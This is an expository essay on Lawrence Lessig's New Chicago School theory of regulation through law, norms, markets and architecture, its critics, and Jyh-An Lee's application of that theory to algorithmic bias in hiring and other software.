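# The New Chicago School of Regulation and Algorithmic Bias

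## The New Chicago School and the four things that regulate behavior

The New Chicago School is an approach to studying regulation that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig named in 1997 and set out in an article the following year. He identified four kinds of constraint on behavior: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, by which he meant the physical or technical make-up of the world. He argued that lawmakers can influence behavior by changing norms, markets and architecture as well as through direct legal rules, so that a tax, a school lesson or a change in the design of a car can partly substitute for a prohibition.

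Lessig developed the approach for the early internet, when many people believed that no government could control what happened there. Others have since used it in fields as distant as environmental law, and in 2022 the legal scholar Jyh-An Lee applied it to algorithmic bias, roughly the unfair differences in how computer systems treat groups of people. Someone whom a program has turned down for a job or an apartment may never learn that a program was involved, and a ban on discrimination does little for people who cannot tell that anyone has broken it. Pressure on the software's makers through prices, reputation or design rules might reduce discrimination that the ban misses. How much it can do so depends on the nature of each of the four constraints.

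### Who enforces what, and when

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, starts with law in its simplest form, an order backed by a penalty. A legislature orders people not to drive faster than 55 miles an hour, or not to deduct more than half the cost of a business meal from their taxes. Police, prosecutors and courts impose the penalty after the act, so the law relies on the threat of it to prevent the act. A driver who thinks no patrol car is nearby can speed, and will usually go unpunished. Lessig acknowledges that law does more than this, but sets the rest aside for the sake of the argument.

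Social norms are a community's shared expectations about how its members should behave. Other people, rather than officials, enforce them by frowning, scolding or shutting the offender out. In Lessig's online examples from the 1990s, someone who brought up party politics in a discussion group about knitting could expect abuse, and someone who posted too much would have their messages filtered out by other members. These punishments, like a court's, come after the act. But a norm can also work beforehand, once a person has absorbed it so thoroughly that they no longer want to break it. Many people who would never tell a racist joke, for example, have not considered how likely they would be to get rebuked.

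Markets constrain behavior through price. Buyers and sellers enforce the constraint by refusing to trade on other terms, and it applies at the same moment as the act, as when a smoker hands over money and gets a pack of cigarettes. Where price does not hold people back, a cruder constraint may. When the online service AOL switched from hourly charges to a flat fee, busy signals limited access instead. Lessig adds that markets themselves depend on law, since people can hardly trade without property and contracts.

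Architecture includes everything about the physical world that makes an action possible, hard or impossible, whether people built it or found it that way. A wall keeps a snoop from looking in. A highway and train tracks between two neighborhoods make it harder for the residents to mix. Software does the same online, and Lessig calls it "code." For example, a site that asks for a password keeps out anyone who lacks one. Architecture, like price, constrains people at the moment they act, whereas a fine comes afterward. Once architecture is in place, it needs no enforcer.

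Lessig had already drawn this contrast in his 1997 essay *The Constitution of Code*. People can choose to disobey a law or a norm and risk the consequences, but they can't choose to see through a wall. Software is unusual because it constrains users much as a wall does, yet a programmer wrote it and can rewrite it. The essay listed only three constraints (law, norms and what Lessig then called "nature") and mentioned the market only in a footnote. Within two years, Lessig had made the market a fourth constraint.

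The difference in timing matters a good deal when software evaluates people. If a hiring program scores an applicant below the cutoff, it stops the application much as a wall stops a pedestrian, without anyone threatening or scolding the applicant. The program affects applicants even if they don't know it exists, whereas a statute deters only people who have some idea of what it forbids.

### The sum of the four

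In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) depicts a regulated person as a "pathetic dot" constrained by law, social norms, the market and architecture. His main example is smoking. The law bans cigarette sales to anyone under eighteen, and smoking is prohibited on flights, but police do not patrol the streets for smokers, and the law constrains most American smokers less than norms do. Norms lead smokers to ask permission before lighting up in someone's car, but not at a picnic. The market constrains smoking through the price of cigarettes and the range of brands on sale. Architecture here means the design of the cigarette itself. Nicotine makes smoking hard to give up, a strong smell limits where people can smoke, and a smokeless product can be used almost anywhere. Lessig concludes that the regulation of smoking is the sum of these four constraints.

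The total constraint on a behavior can change a great deal while the law stays the same. Lessig's example is children's access to pornography. In an ordinary shop, a child's age is hard to disguise, so sellers can apply both the law and the norm against selling to minors. On the internet of the 1990s, the same statute and the same public disapproval would have constrained access much less, because the architecture did not reveal visitors' ages.

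Privacy follows the same pattern. If a store employee followed a shopper and wrote down every item the shopper looked at, the shopper would notice and could decide to shop elsewhere. Online, the shopper does not notice the tracking and so never faces that choice. When software sorts people by a score, those to whom it gives low scores generally cannot see it happen either.

"Sum" is a loose word here, because Lessig gives no common unit for adding a prison term to a neighbor's contempt, and says that each constraint imposes a different kind of burden. The constraints also affect one another. A norm against selling blood keeps blood off the market, and a market may appear where the norm fades. Cheaper building materials make architecture easier to change. The most awkward case for simple addition is drug sentencing, where Lessig draws on the legal scholar Tracey Meares. She argued that very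 harsh sentences break up the communities whose disapproval had kept drug use down. If Meares is right, a legislature can strengthen the legal constraint and still reduce the total constraint on drug use. Lessig concludes that nobody can work out the net effect in advance.

The model does not predict much by itself. It is closer to a checklist, and a regulator who goes through it will at least consider four influences on behavior instead of one. The regulator still needs evidence from the particular case to tell whether a given measure strengthens or weakens the others.

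### Direct and indirect regulation

Law is special among the four because it is the one governments change most deliberately, and they can use it to change the other three. Lessig therefore distinguishes direct from indirect regulation. In direct regulation, lawmakers tell people what to do and threaten a penalty for disobeying. In indirect regulation, they change norms, markets or architecture to alter what people do.

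Suppose that a government wants its citizens to smoke less. In Lessig's working of the example it has four ways to go about it.

A government can ban smoking, as Arizona and Colorado did in certain public places. This is direct regulation, and anyone who smokes despite the ban risks a penalty.

The government can tax cigarettes. The tax raises the price, so some people buy fewer packs or never start, even though no one has ordered them to.

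A government can pay for an advertising campaign against smoking. The Massachusetts public health department sponsored six 30-second films about Pam Laffin, a woman who was slowly suffocating from emphysema. If such films work, they do so by changing what smokers and the people around them think of smoking.

The government can also regulate the architecture of cigarettes by making manufacturers reduce or remove the nicotine, which makes cigarettes less addictive and easier to give up.

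Only the ban imposes a legal obligation on smokers. A nicotine limit binds a handful of companies, and an advertising campaign binds nobody. This shift accounts for much of the appeal of indirect regulation. Enforcing a smoking ban requires monitoring every bar and waiting room, while enforcing a nicotine limit requires inspectors at a few factories. Each of the four measures is still a legal act, and whoever takes it needs the authority to do so. Lessig's footnote on limiting nicotine gives an example of this constraint. The Food and Drug Administration issued rules on cigarettes in 1996, but two years later a federal appeals court held that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco products as companies customarily sold them.

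Lessig's proposal for keeping children away from online pornography applies the idea to software. Congress had tried twice to regulate the supply of such material to minors, and courts had stopped it both times. Lessig suggested a statute requiring browser makers to offer a "kids-mode" that signals to every site that the user is a minor, with a password to switch it off. Sites that received the signal would have to block material harmful to minors and refrain from collecting data that identified the child. Two companies produced about 90 percent of browsers at the time, which in Lessig's view made them too prominent to evade the law.

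This statute combines a rule about design with a direct legal duty on websites. Lessig imagined the FBI enforcing that duty with an automated browser that would roam the web in kids-mode and report the sites that let it in. He presents the scheme as an illustration of how law can work through code, and it is one, but the signal has no effect unless the law also requires sites to act on it.

*Code* also considers what a government might do about the social and physical barriers that disabled people face. The traditional approach is a law that directly forbids discrimination on the basis of physical disability. The government could also try to change norms by teaching children differently, change the market by subsidizing companies that hire disabled workers, or rewrite building codes so that wheelchair users can get through the door. For the last of these, Lessig had in mind the Americans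 with Disabilities Act, which requires builders to design buildings that don't shut disabled people out. A building that has only stairs excludes wheelchair users even if no one inside is prejudiced.

He treats the four as alternative means to one end, each with some effect and some drawbacks, and thinks the government should choose whichever regulates most effectively. That is reasonable for cigarettes, but with discrimination it also matters whether the victim gets a claim they can enforce. A ban on discrimination gives the victim a claim against whoever discriminated. A subsidy to employers gives the victim no claim, even if a company turns down both the subsidy and the applicant. A design rule may or may not give one, depending on who can enforce it. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a wheelchair user can sue over a new shop with steps at its entrance. If only a building inspector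 could enforce the same rule, the wheelchair user would have to wait for the inspector to act.

People can use architecture to discriminate on purpose. Lessig repeats the story that Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of twentieth-century New York, built low bridges on Long Island so that buses could not pass under them, which kept African Americans, who mostly relied on public transportation, away from the public beaches. Historians have disputed the story. But the mechanism it describes is real enough, and architecture belongs in any account of unequal treatment because a rule about the height of a bridge can exclude people of one race without mentioning race.

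### Which mix is optimal

Governments rarely rely on a single method. They tax tobacco, restrict its sale, and advertise against it, and Lessig notes that the United States government subsidized tobacco farming at the same time. The question for a regulator, he writes, is which mix of methods is optimal.

Part of the answer is a comparison of costs and benefits, which Lessig illustrates with the theft of car radios. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, and if thieves believed the threat, most would stop. Or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car, so that a stolen radio is worthless. The lock may well cost the public less than the prisons would, and it avoids a punishment that is barbaric for so small a crime. But the cheaper measure is not always the more decent one. Life in prison for a parking violation would probably be very efficient, since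 almost nobody would park illegally after a few examples, but it would be monstrous. "Optimal" for Lessig therefore includes the values a measure carries as well as the cost of getting people to comply. He does not say how to trade these against each other, and it is hard to see how a general theory could.

The rest of the answer depends on what Lessig calls plasticity, or how easily someone can change a given constraint. Lessig suggests that norms may be the best instrument in a small, close-knit community, where people care what the others think. As the community loosens, law or the market may become the next best instrument. It was hard to change behavior through buildings in tenth-century Europe, but a manager in a modern office with movable partitions can do it by the following week by putting in transparent cubicles.

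In 1997 Lessig had made a stronger claim about software. He argued that law is the easiest constraint to change in the physical world, but that the reverse is true online, where programmers can rewrite code quickly while legal rules are weak and, across borders, rigid. He expected governments to respond by regulating code instead of conduct, and he cited an early example. When telephone networks went digital, calls no longer followed a predictable path, which made them harder for the police to tap. In the Digital Telephony Act of 1994, Congress required telephone companies to choose a network design that made wiretaps possible, rather than raising the penalties for crimes that had become harder to detect.

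Lessig's own work qualifies this in two ways. First, code is easy to change for whoever controls it, and a footnote in *The Law of the Horse* makes the government's power over the net depend partly on who owns its code. Second, users can sometimes escape a change in code. Lessig observes that a change to the software of a small discussion site has little hold over its users, who can leave, while a change to a large service that is hard to leave has much more. People can also write code to get around a rule, as the makers of file-sharing programs did with copyright, a point Lessig takes from the legal scholar Tim Wu.

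For the company that runs it, a program that screens job applicants or prices loans is about as plastic as architecture gets. An applicant cannot change it, and often cannot avoid it by going elsewhere if other employers use the same product. On Lessig's reasoning, this makes the program's design attractive for a government to regulate. But the government has to act on the company, because only the company can change the program, and a company that would rather not change it knows more about the program than the regulator does. Lessig's account of the optimal mix deals more with which constraints can be changed than with whether anyone has a reason to change them.

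### Where the name came from

The old Chicago School, in law, is the law and economics tradition that grew up around the University of Chicago. Its members asked whether legal rules were efficient and tended to trust private bargains over government commands. Ronald Coase, one of its founding figures, is best known for the idea that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs little, people will trade those rights until they reach whoever values them most, no matter who held them at the start. In the 1990s a second line of work drew lawyers' attention to norms. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) described neighbors who settled their disputes cooperatively, without regard to the law.

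Lessig (1998), in *The New Chicago School*, set out to combine the economic and norm-based accounts of behavior. He shared their interest in the forces outside law that constrain people, but rejected the old Chicago school's conclusion that law should step aside because these other forces regulate so well. In a passage that Czarnezki and Schindler (2018) quote at length in *President Trump, the New Chicago School and the Future of Environmental Law*, Lessig wrote that the old school's moral was "that the state should do less", while the new school treats the same forces as extra tools for an active government and hopes "that the state can do more". In Lessig's view, there is never really a choice between law and something else, because norms, markets and buildings are already partly the product of law. One can only ask how far a given constraint depends on law and how far law could change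 it.

The same lever can therefore belong to either school. Czarnezki and Schindler, who write about environmental law, describe private certification schemes such as that of the Forest Stewardship Council, which arose because public regulation had fallen short. These schemes belong to the old school because private parties act and the state stays out. They also describe a European Union directive that encourages public bodies to buy sustainable goods. This uses the state's own purchases to move a market, so it belongs to the new school. They expected the first Trump administration to push environmental policy back toward the old school. The distinction is just as useful for algorithmic bias, since a company that adopts a code of ethics on its own initiative may publish the same document as one that does so because a statute rewards it.

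The date of the school's naming is slightly unclear. Czarnezki and Schindler put it at a conference in 1998, but they also quote the law professor Eric Posner, who told a University of Chicago panel in late 1997 that Lessig had coined the term at a symposium "last spring". The panel met soon after an article by Jeffrey Rosen in *The New Yorker* had made the name known. So Lessig announced the name in the spring of 1997 and published his article on the school a year later.

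In the discussion that Bernstein, Epstein and colleagues (1998) published as *The New Chicago School: Myth or Reality?*, Posner said that the school's supposed members had no method in common. He used game theory, Meares used sociology and Randal Picker ran computer models. Posner said they also disagreed about what governments should do and shared only an interest in norms. He thought the label would have disappeared at once if the press had not picked it up. He gave odds of one in five that critics would create the school by attacking it, since they would first have to describe it. Posner seems right about the group of scholars, but Lessig's scheme of four constraints has lasted, and people can use it without belonging to a school.

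Lessig was meanwhile arguing with another Chicago figure, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the law school. At a conference there on the law of cyberspace, Easterbrook told specialists that their subject was no more a field than "the law of the horse". The joke came from a former dean, Gerhard Casper, who had been proud that Chicago offered no such course. Easterbrook (1996) explained the problem with such a course in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. Plenty of cases involve people selling horses, racing them or getting kicked by them, but a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries. Easterbrook thought students would do far better to learn the general rules of property, contract and tort, and then apply them to horses.

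Easterbrook's serious point was that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and that whatever they did know would soon be out of date. The law had not even caught up with the photocopier. Nobody could be sure when a researcher might legally copy a journal article, so publishers and readers could not bargain sensibly over copies, and publishers charged libraries enormous subscriptions instead. Easterbrook concluded that lawmakers who had done so badly with a machine everyone understood should not tailor rules to one that hardly anyone did. "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements," he wrote. He thought government should clarify existing rights, create property rights where they were missing, and help people bargain.

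One of Easterbrook's suggestions is surprisingly close to Lessig's thinking because it is a form of regulation by code. He proposed a technical standard under which each file would carry its own terms for copying and payment, and computers would read the terms and make the payments automatically. But Easterbrook wanted private standard-setting bodies to write the code, perhaps in competition with one another, while Lessig wanted people to see that a government could write it too.

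Lessig answered that cyberspace did have something to teach about law in general, which was the test Easterbrook had set. Anyone can see that design regulates behavior online, and lawyers who see it there will also notice it in the design of streets and cigarettes. They will then have to ask what limits should apply when a government regulates through design, since citizens may not recognize that the government is responsible. In *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law*, Lessig later restated the challenge more carefully, saying that Easterbrook's claim was less that no law of cyberspace existed than that academics should not talk as if one did, because general rules are the better way to learn any special field.

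In this form, the challenge survives Lessig's reply. One can accept that code regulates and still think that general rules, applied well, are the right response. The same choice comes up with biased software. Countries that already forbid discrimination in hiring and housing can apply those laws to a program as they would to a manager, or they can write new laws for algorithms. Easterbrook's worry about lawmakers who do not understand the technology favors using the existing laws. Lessig's point that design can exclude people without anyone ordering it is a reason to doubt that those laws will always cover such exclusion.

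### Algorithmic bias and the two kinds of discrimination

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a computer system treats or affects groups of people, where the differences are unjustified or unlawful. A program that makes mistakes at random may be a bad program, but it is not biased in this sense. Some systematic differences are also justified, such as when a test for airline pilots fails people with poor eyesight because pilots need to see well.

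The bias has two main sources. One is training data, the past records developers use to build a model. The model is the part of the system that turns information about a person into a prediction or score. If a company's managers favored men for twenty years, a model trained on their decisions to predict which applicants succeed will tend to favor men. A model also makes more mistakes about members of a group that hardly appears in the records, because it has had little data on them to learn from.

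The other source is the design of the model, including what the developers ask it to predict, what information they give it, and where they set the cutoff. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might have a program predict future medical spending, on the theory that sick people cost more. If doctors have spent less on one group than on another with the same illnesses, the program will rank that group as healthier than it is. This can happen even when the spending records are accurate, because the developers chose to treat spending as a measure of sickness.

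American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A clear example is an employer who tells a program to mark down every applicant over fifty-five. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The power company had required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not call for them, which screened out Black applicants at a much higher rate. The company could be liable without intending that result. British and European lawyers use the roughly equivalent terms direct and indirect discrimination, which are unrelated to direct and indirect regulation.

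Software more often falls under disparate impact, because few developers write a rule about race or sex into a program. Leaving those characteristics out does not prevent it. A hiring program that is not given an applicant's sex may still give points for an unbroken work history, and so reject more women than men, because more women have taken years off to raise children. If the program passes 60% of men and only 30% of women, whether the disparity is unlawful depends on whether the employer can show that an unbroken history matters for the job, and on whether another test would have worked as well with less harm to women.

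## Early objections to regulating indirectly

Lessig did not think a government should regulate through design just because it works. He ends *The Law of the Horse* by asking that citizens be able to see when their government is regulating through software, and that the software do no more than the government has a good reason to do. Both requests came from cases in which he thought American officials had gone wrong.

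### Regulation that people do not recognize

When a government bans smoking, people who dislike the ban know whom to vote out. Lessig worries that indirect regulation can escape this check, and his main example is *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. The Reagan administration wanted fewer women to have abortions, but *Roe v. Wade* prevented it from banning abortion. It could have posted notices in the family planning clinics it funded, saying that it believed women should choose life, but Lessig thinks most patients would have dismissed them as politics. Instead, the administration told the clinics' doctors not to recommend or discuss abortion as a method of family planning. If a patient asked about it, the doctor was to reply that such advice was "simply beyond the scope of this program".

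Many patients would conclude that their own doctor was steering them away from abortion, as Laurence Tribe argued to the Court for the clinics' side, which lost. The message worked better because patients did not connect it with the government.

Lessig also uses the example of Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island, a story he presents as fact, citing Robert Caro's 1974 biography. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges and others have since disputed it, partly because the rules for such parkways kept buses off them anyway. If so, an ordinary traffic rule that anyone could have looked up excluded the buses, which makes the bridges a weak example of hidden regulation. A low bridge would, however, still be there after the rule was repealed.

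A decision made through architecture can still be obvious. Drivers who cross a speed bump at an airport know that someone chose to put it there. Lessig claims that people find it harder to recognize a decision when it is built into software. AOL limited some of its chat rooms to 23 people, and users probably thought this was technically necessary, but AOL could just as well have chosen 230.

Publishing a rule informs lawyers and journalists, but it does much less for the people the rule affects unless someone is also required to tell them what is going on. The clinic rule in *Rust* was a published regulation, and patients still did not know why their doctors said so little. A law ordering companies to redesign their hiring programs could leave job applicants similarly uninformed, even though a legislature has to debate and publish it like any other law.

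### Rules that reach too far

Lessig's other worry is that a change in design can restrict more than it was meant to. In 1998 Congress made it a felony to break the software locks that protect copyrighted works. Copyright law lets people use a work without permission for some purposes, such as parody, but the new law punished people for breaking a lock even for those purposes. It thus protected the lock more strongly than the copyright. Lessig thought Congress could easily have written a narrower law, for example by making lock-breaking an aggravating factor in copyright infringement.

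Online pornography raised the same problem. Lessig's "kids-mode" browser would have told a website only that the user was a minor. A government could instead encourage adults to carry digital certificates stating their age, and perhaps also their name, sex and citizenship. The certificates would keep children off pornographic sites just as well. But once most people carried them, governments could also use them to control who gambles online or to restrict access to a site by where people live, which is much more regulation than protecting children requires.

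Direct rules can also be too broad, but a legislature can repeal them. A new technical capacity tends to remain, and other people find uses for it. A law against biased software could easily create such a capacity. To check whether a hiring program treats racial groups differently, somebody has to know the applicants' race. The law could have an outside auditor hold that information only during the test, or it could make every employer keep it permanently. Either would allow the test, but the permanent file would also help an employer who wanted to discriminate.

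### Why Lessig did not trust self-regulation

Despite these warnings, Lessig thought it would be worse for governments to leave software to its makers and users, at least for privacy. Each company that collects data online gains a good deal from it, while each user loses only a little. The companies also pay for much of the internet's development. Lessig therefore expected them to get the design they wanted, even if users lost more in total than the companies gained. Some organizations were working for better privacy, but they had far less money and market power. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, told Congress that it had not yet seen effective self-regulation, and Lessig, writing the following year, saw no sign that it would emerge.

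The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, had already developed a technical remedy called P3P. People would state their privacy preferences once, and their software would then negotiate with each site they visited. But a site that could take the data for free had no reason to negotiate. Lessig therefore proposed that the government make personal data the property of the person it describes, with penalties for taking it without consent. Companies would then have a reason to adopt software that made consent easy to obtain. The change in law would thus create a market in personal data, and companies in that market would fund the change in architecture.

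He had no more faith in norms, and his account of junk email explains why. In the late 1990s a spammer could buy ten million addresses for $100. Volunteers responded with blacklists of mail systems that let strangers send messages through them, and subscribers to a blacklist rejected all mail from the listed systems. In late 1998 one such list, the Open Relay Blocking System, added the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without notice. MIT had its own methods of limiting spam and saw no reason to change them. When Hewlett-Packard's system began to reject mail from MIT, MIT's network administrator planned to reject all mail from Hewlett-Packard in return. The dispute ended only because the blacklist's internet provider cut it off for breaking the provider's rules.

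Most of the people who lost their mail had done nothing wrong, and the spammers could keep sending spam. Lessig did not blame the volunteers, since nobody else was policing spam, but he preferred a law that treated it as trespass or required senders to label it.

Lessig also objected to comparing software to a contract. A court can refuse to enforce a contract if a term is too harsh or the parties made a mistake, whereas software carries out the term regardless. He wanted the law to step in when software displaced public values of this kind. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* places the danger in a longer history. The American founders feared the federal government, John Stuart Mill feared the pressure of social norms, and many twentieth-century progressives worried about the injustices of the market. In Lessig's view, code had become the new threat to liberty, and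 people missed it because they thought of liberty only as freedom from government.

Lessig, who invented the four-part scheme, was thus a critic of leaving important values to markets and norms. His argument about privacy applies well to software that evaluates people. Employers pay for a hiring program, so its maker has to please them, while the applicants are scattered and pay nothing. The same imbalance is a reason to doubt the ethics codes that technology companies write for themselves. In one respect, applicants are better off than the internet users Lessig wrote about, for whom he had to invent a legal right before they had anything to bargain with. Applicants already have a right not to suffer discrimination, though they have trouble finding out when someone has violated it.

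### Can social pressure replace coercion?

Richard Epstein, a Chicago law professor known for defending property rights and limited government, took part in the same 1997 panel as Eric Posner. He held that social sanctions supplement legal coercion but cannot replace it.

Epstein's claim is too strong as a general claim. Ellickson found that whalers used at least three customs to decide which ship owned a harpooned whale, depending on the kind of whale and local conditions. The customs worked because whalers dealt mainly with other whalers, and one who cheated would have to face the rest. A rejected applicant and the company that made the hiring software usually never meet, and the company loses nothing if the applicant thinks badly of it. The claim holds up much better among strangers like these, and the fight over junk email also supports it.

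Lessig can accept most of this, because he wanted governments to use norms in addition to laws, not in place of them. The objection is more damaging to the old Chicago conclusion that governments can rely less on law because norms regulate so well.

Norms can also be the source of the harm. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, gives an example from the American South, where lynching enforced a norm against sex between Black and white people. He warns that regulating through norms may take few resources but can let discrimination continue out of sight. Where a community shares a prejudice, its disapproval falls on the victims, who need coercive law to protect them.

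### Is software really architecture?

Grimmelmann's main disagreement with Lessig is about software. Lessig classed it as architecture because a program, like a locked door, works without supervision and stops people before they act. Grimmelmann agrees that software is automated and immediate in this way, but thinks the comparison overlooks its plasticity. Programmers can create nearly anything they can describe precisely, without the limits that materials like concrete impose on builders. His example is a virtual soda machine that gives all its cans to anyone who pays a dime during a particular five minutes before dawn, on one Wednesday a month, and then quickly presses the cola button three times. A statute couldapply conditions that intricate, which a wall could not do. Grimmelmann concludes that software is a modality of its own, with four distinctive traits.

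One early objection was that software follows rules and cannot apply standards. A speed limit of 55 is a rule because it settles every case in advance, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard because someone has to judge each case. A program uses only the facts its programmer decided to include, so it cannot make exceptions for special circumstances the programmer left out. This is a problem for discrimination law, which depends on standards. A programmer can easily make a program compare the rates at which men and women pass a test, but someone has to judge whether the employer has a good enough reason for the difference.

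Software can also be opaque. Users see that they can't do something, but not why, and may not realize that anyone chose to prevent it. Most media players of the time did not let people save a broadcast to their own computer, usually because copyright owners objected, but a user could easily take this for a technical limit. Grimmelmann adds that people encounter a program one case at a time, which can make systematic discrimination very hard to detect. A woman rejected by a hiring program would need the results of many other applicants to see that it rejects women more often than men.

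Software also applies its rules every time, so people cannot ignore them. Two neighbors who are happy with their own arrangement can ignore the law, because courts wait for a complaint. Some people who bought songs from Apple's iTunes store found that the songs stopped working when they moved to another country, although copyright law did not prohibit the move. A judge who keeps seeing unfair results can make an exception, but a programmer may never learn of such cases, because she can tell only that the program has applied the rule.

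Finally, software is fragile. In one common programming language, typing one equals sign instead of two changes a value when the programmer meant to compare it with another. Errors this small have let hackers into operating systems. Unlike a clerk, who will usually check the sum after getting an absurd answer, a program may crash or keep producing wrong answers until someone notices.

Grimmelmann uses the traits as a checklist. Online marketplaces do well on it, because trading needs clear rules and a breakdown at eBay does not damage the goods. The software locks on music and films do badly, because someone who finds one flaw in a lock can extract a song and share it with everyone else. Grimmelmann regards the 1998 law against breaking the locks as an open admission that software could not protect copyright alone.

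Programs that screen job applicants would also do badly on most of the list, since the decisions need judgment, the applicants deserve reasons and mistakes are serious. But the programs should be compared with the managers who would otherwise decide, who are often opaque and inconsistent too. An auditor can at least test a program on thousands of invented applications, changing one detail at a time, which no manager would tolerate.

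Grimmelmann's objection refines Lessig's theory more than it refutes it. Lessig had already stressed how easily programmers can rewrite code, and a scheme with five constraints works much like one with four. Grimmelmann improves the theory by explaining what a regulator should expect from a rule that takes the form of software.

Parts of Grimmelmann's account are dated. He assumed that a programmer has chosen which facts count, but a model trained on past records can pick up patterns that nobody chose. He partly anticipated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer whose programmers could not explain its moves. He also wrote that computers could not hold a sustained conversation with their users. Language models now do so easily, but the reasons a model generates for a decision may not be the ones that produced it, so opacity is still a problem.

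### Cookies, podcasts and the limits of choice

Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, complained that legal scholars cited Lessig politely without examining his theory closely. His two main criticisms were that Lessig writes as if commerce mechanically determined how technology develops and technology then mechanically determined how people live, and that Lessig reduces social problems to a lack of informed choice.

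One piece of evidence for the billiard-ball charge is the history of cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor. In Lessig's version, Netscape introduced them in 1994 to make online commerce possible, and commercial pressure then turned them into a means of tracking people. Mayer-Schonberger, who had corresponded with the Netscape engineer responsible, found a more complicated history. The engineers wanted to solve a technical problem, since the web kept no record of a visitor from one page to the next. They also considered other uses, such as stopping people from voting twice in online polls. They expected the browser to delete its cookies when the user closed it.

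Online shops then found ways to make cookies last longer. Privacy experts and some users objected, and in 1997 the engineers wrote a new standard under which browsers would discard cookies at the end of a session unless the user chose to keep them. Browser makers also added controls for refusing cookies. No government had threatened the browser makers, and since they gave their browsers away, unhappy users could not reduce their revenues.

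Podcasts also depended on people using a product in ways its maker had not planned. Apple introduced the iPod in 2001 for playing music people copied from their CDs. In 2003 a programmer, Kevin Marks, demonstrated a way to download audio files from the internet and move them onto the device. Apple did not add podcasts to its software until 2005. Mayer-Schonberger argues that nobody could have predicted this from Apple's commercial interests.

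The cookie story is the better test because it involves the value that Lessig expected self-regulation to neglect. It shows that conscientious engineers and vocal critics can change a design. But it is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it looks, because most people leave defaults alone, and Mayer-Schonberger does not dispute Lessig's statement that browsers accepted cookies by default. In the following years, cookies became a standard way for advertisers to track people across sites, much as Lessig had feared.

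Lessig was not a strict determinist either. He wrote that cyberspace "has no nature" and mocked the belief that it has to be the way it is. His gloomy predictions were about what would happen if governments did nothing, though Mayer-Schonberger is right that he relied too heavily on the profit motive. Regulators can also learn from the podcasts that users may do something unexpected with a design the law requires, so someone should check the results after the law takes effect.

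Mayer-Schonberger's criticism about choice is harder to answer. He reads Lessig as wanting people to have several products and enough information to choose well among them, so that they can punish a bad company by leaving. This reading is unfair to parts of Lessig's work. The "kids-mode" statute imposes a collective decision on every website, whatever its customers prefer, and Mayer-Schonberger grants that Lessig is not a free-market libertarian. But it is accurate about Lessig's privacy proposal, which would have left each person to bargain over their own data.

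Other scholars had already attacked the proposal. Pamela Samuelson pointed out that markets exist to allocate scarce things, and personal information is not scarce. Paul Schwartz objected that millions of individuals would bargain separately with well-organized companies. Lessig himself makes this argument against self-regulation, and it applies equally to a market that a government has created.

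In the 2006 edition of *Code*, Lessig acknowledged that the property right in personal data had been "resoundingly rejected by critics whose views I respect", and proposed enforceable contracts over that data instead. Unlike a property right, a contract binds only the people who made it, so a user would have no contractual claim against a company that had obtained the data from somebody else. Mayer-Schonberger thought the change left the main problem unsolved, because each user would still face the companies alone.

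He also doubted that governments should force companies to disclose more. Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Friedrich Hayek, think people innovate because they hope to profit for a while from something their rivals do not know. If the law makes them reveal it, they have less reason to innovate. This is a fair objection to making a company publish its source code, but a much weaker one to making it report how many men and women its program passes, since a competitor would learn little from those figures about how the program works. Even perfect disclosure, though, would not make a market in hiring software work for applicants, because the employer chooses the program.

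Mayer-Schonberger preferred the European approach to privacy, which Germany's constitutional court had set out in 1983 as a right to informational self-determination. Under this right, people keep a say in how others use their data even after handing it over. European law also limits how far they can consent to the use of sensitive information, such as facts about their health or religion, so a company cannot always get around the protection by offering a better price. Similarly, an employer cannot escape discrimination law by getting applicants to agree in advance to unequal treatment.

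## Jyh-An Lee's proposal to regulate algorithmic bias indirectly

European privacy law is also the source of a popular remedy for biased software, the right to have an automated decision explained. In *Algorithmic Bias and the New Chicago School*, Lee (2022) writes that most legal scholars propose direct regulation of this kind, through a right to an explanation or a duty of transparency. Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses Lessig's four constraints to show how governments could also regulate bias indirectly. He concludes that an effective policy will be "the right mixture" of direct and indirect regulation, working through architecture, norms, the market and the law.

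Lessig's scheme of four constraints does not depend on his own preferences among them, so people who want to look beyond transparency can still use it. It is a slightly surprising choice for that purpose, since Mayer-Schonberger faulted Lessig for valuing transparency too highly.

### Data, design and programmers

Lee observes that AI systems in government and business increasingly make complicated decisions on their own, with large effects on people's lives. He argues that many of these systems collect or process data in biased ways, and so make prejudiced decisions based on demographic features. He traces the bias to the training data and the design of the model.

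A government choosing how to reduce algorithmic bias would like to know how much each cause contributes to it. If the bias comes mostly from the data, the government should pay for better records or require them. If it comes from careless or prejudiced programmers, professional training might do more good. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) reports an experiment on this question, in which about 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict how well people would do at mathematics. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data and others reminders about bias, technical advice or stronger incentives. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, so hiring a more diverse team may not fix the problem by itself.

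About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives. This is modest evidence for Lee's mixture, because it suggests that a reward for fair software will do more if programmers also have decent data.

Bias can also appear after the programmers have finished. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called this emergent bias, and Katyal (2019) applies their account to machine learning in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is a flight-booking system designed for domestic airlines, which treats them all fairly but puts international airlines at a disadvantage when they join. A hiring program could go wrong in the same way if a company bought it in a country where parents take a few weeks off work and then used it in one where they take a year. The vendor might have tested the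 program honestly, and only the employer would be in a position to notice the problem.

### The right to an explanation

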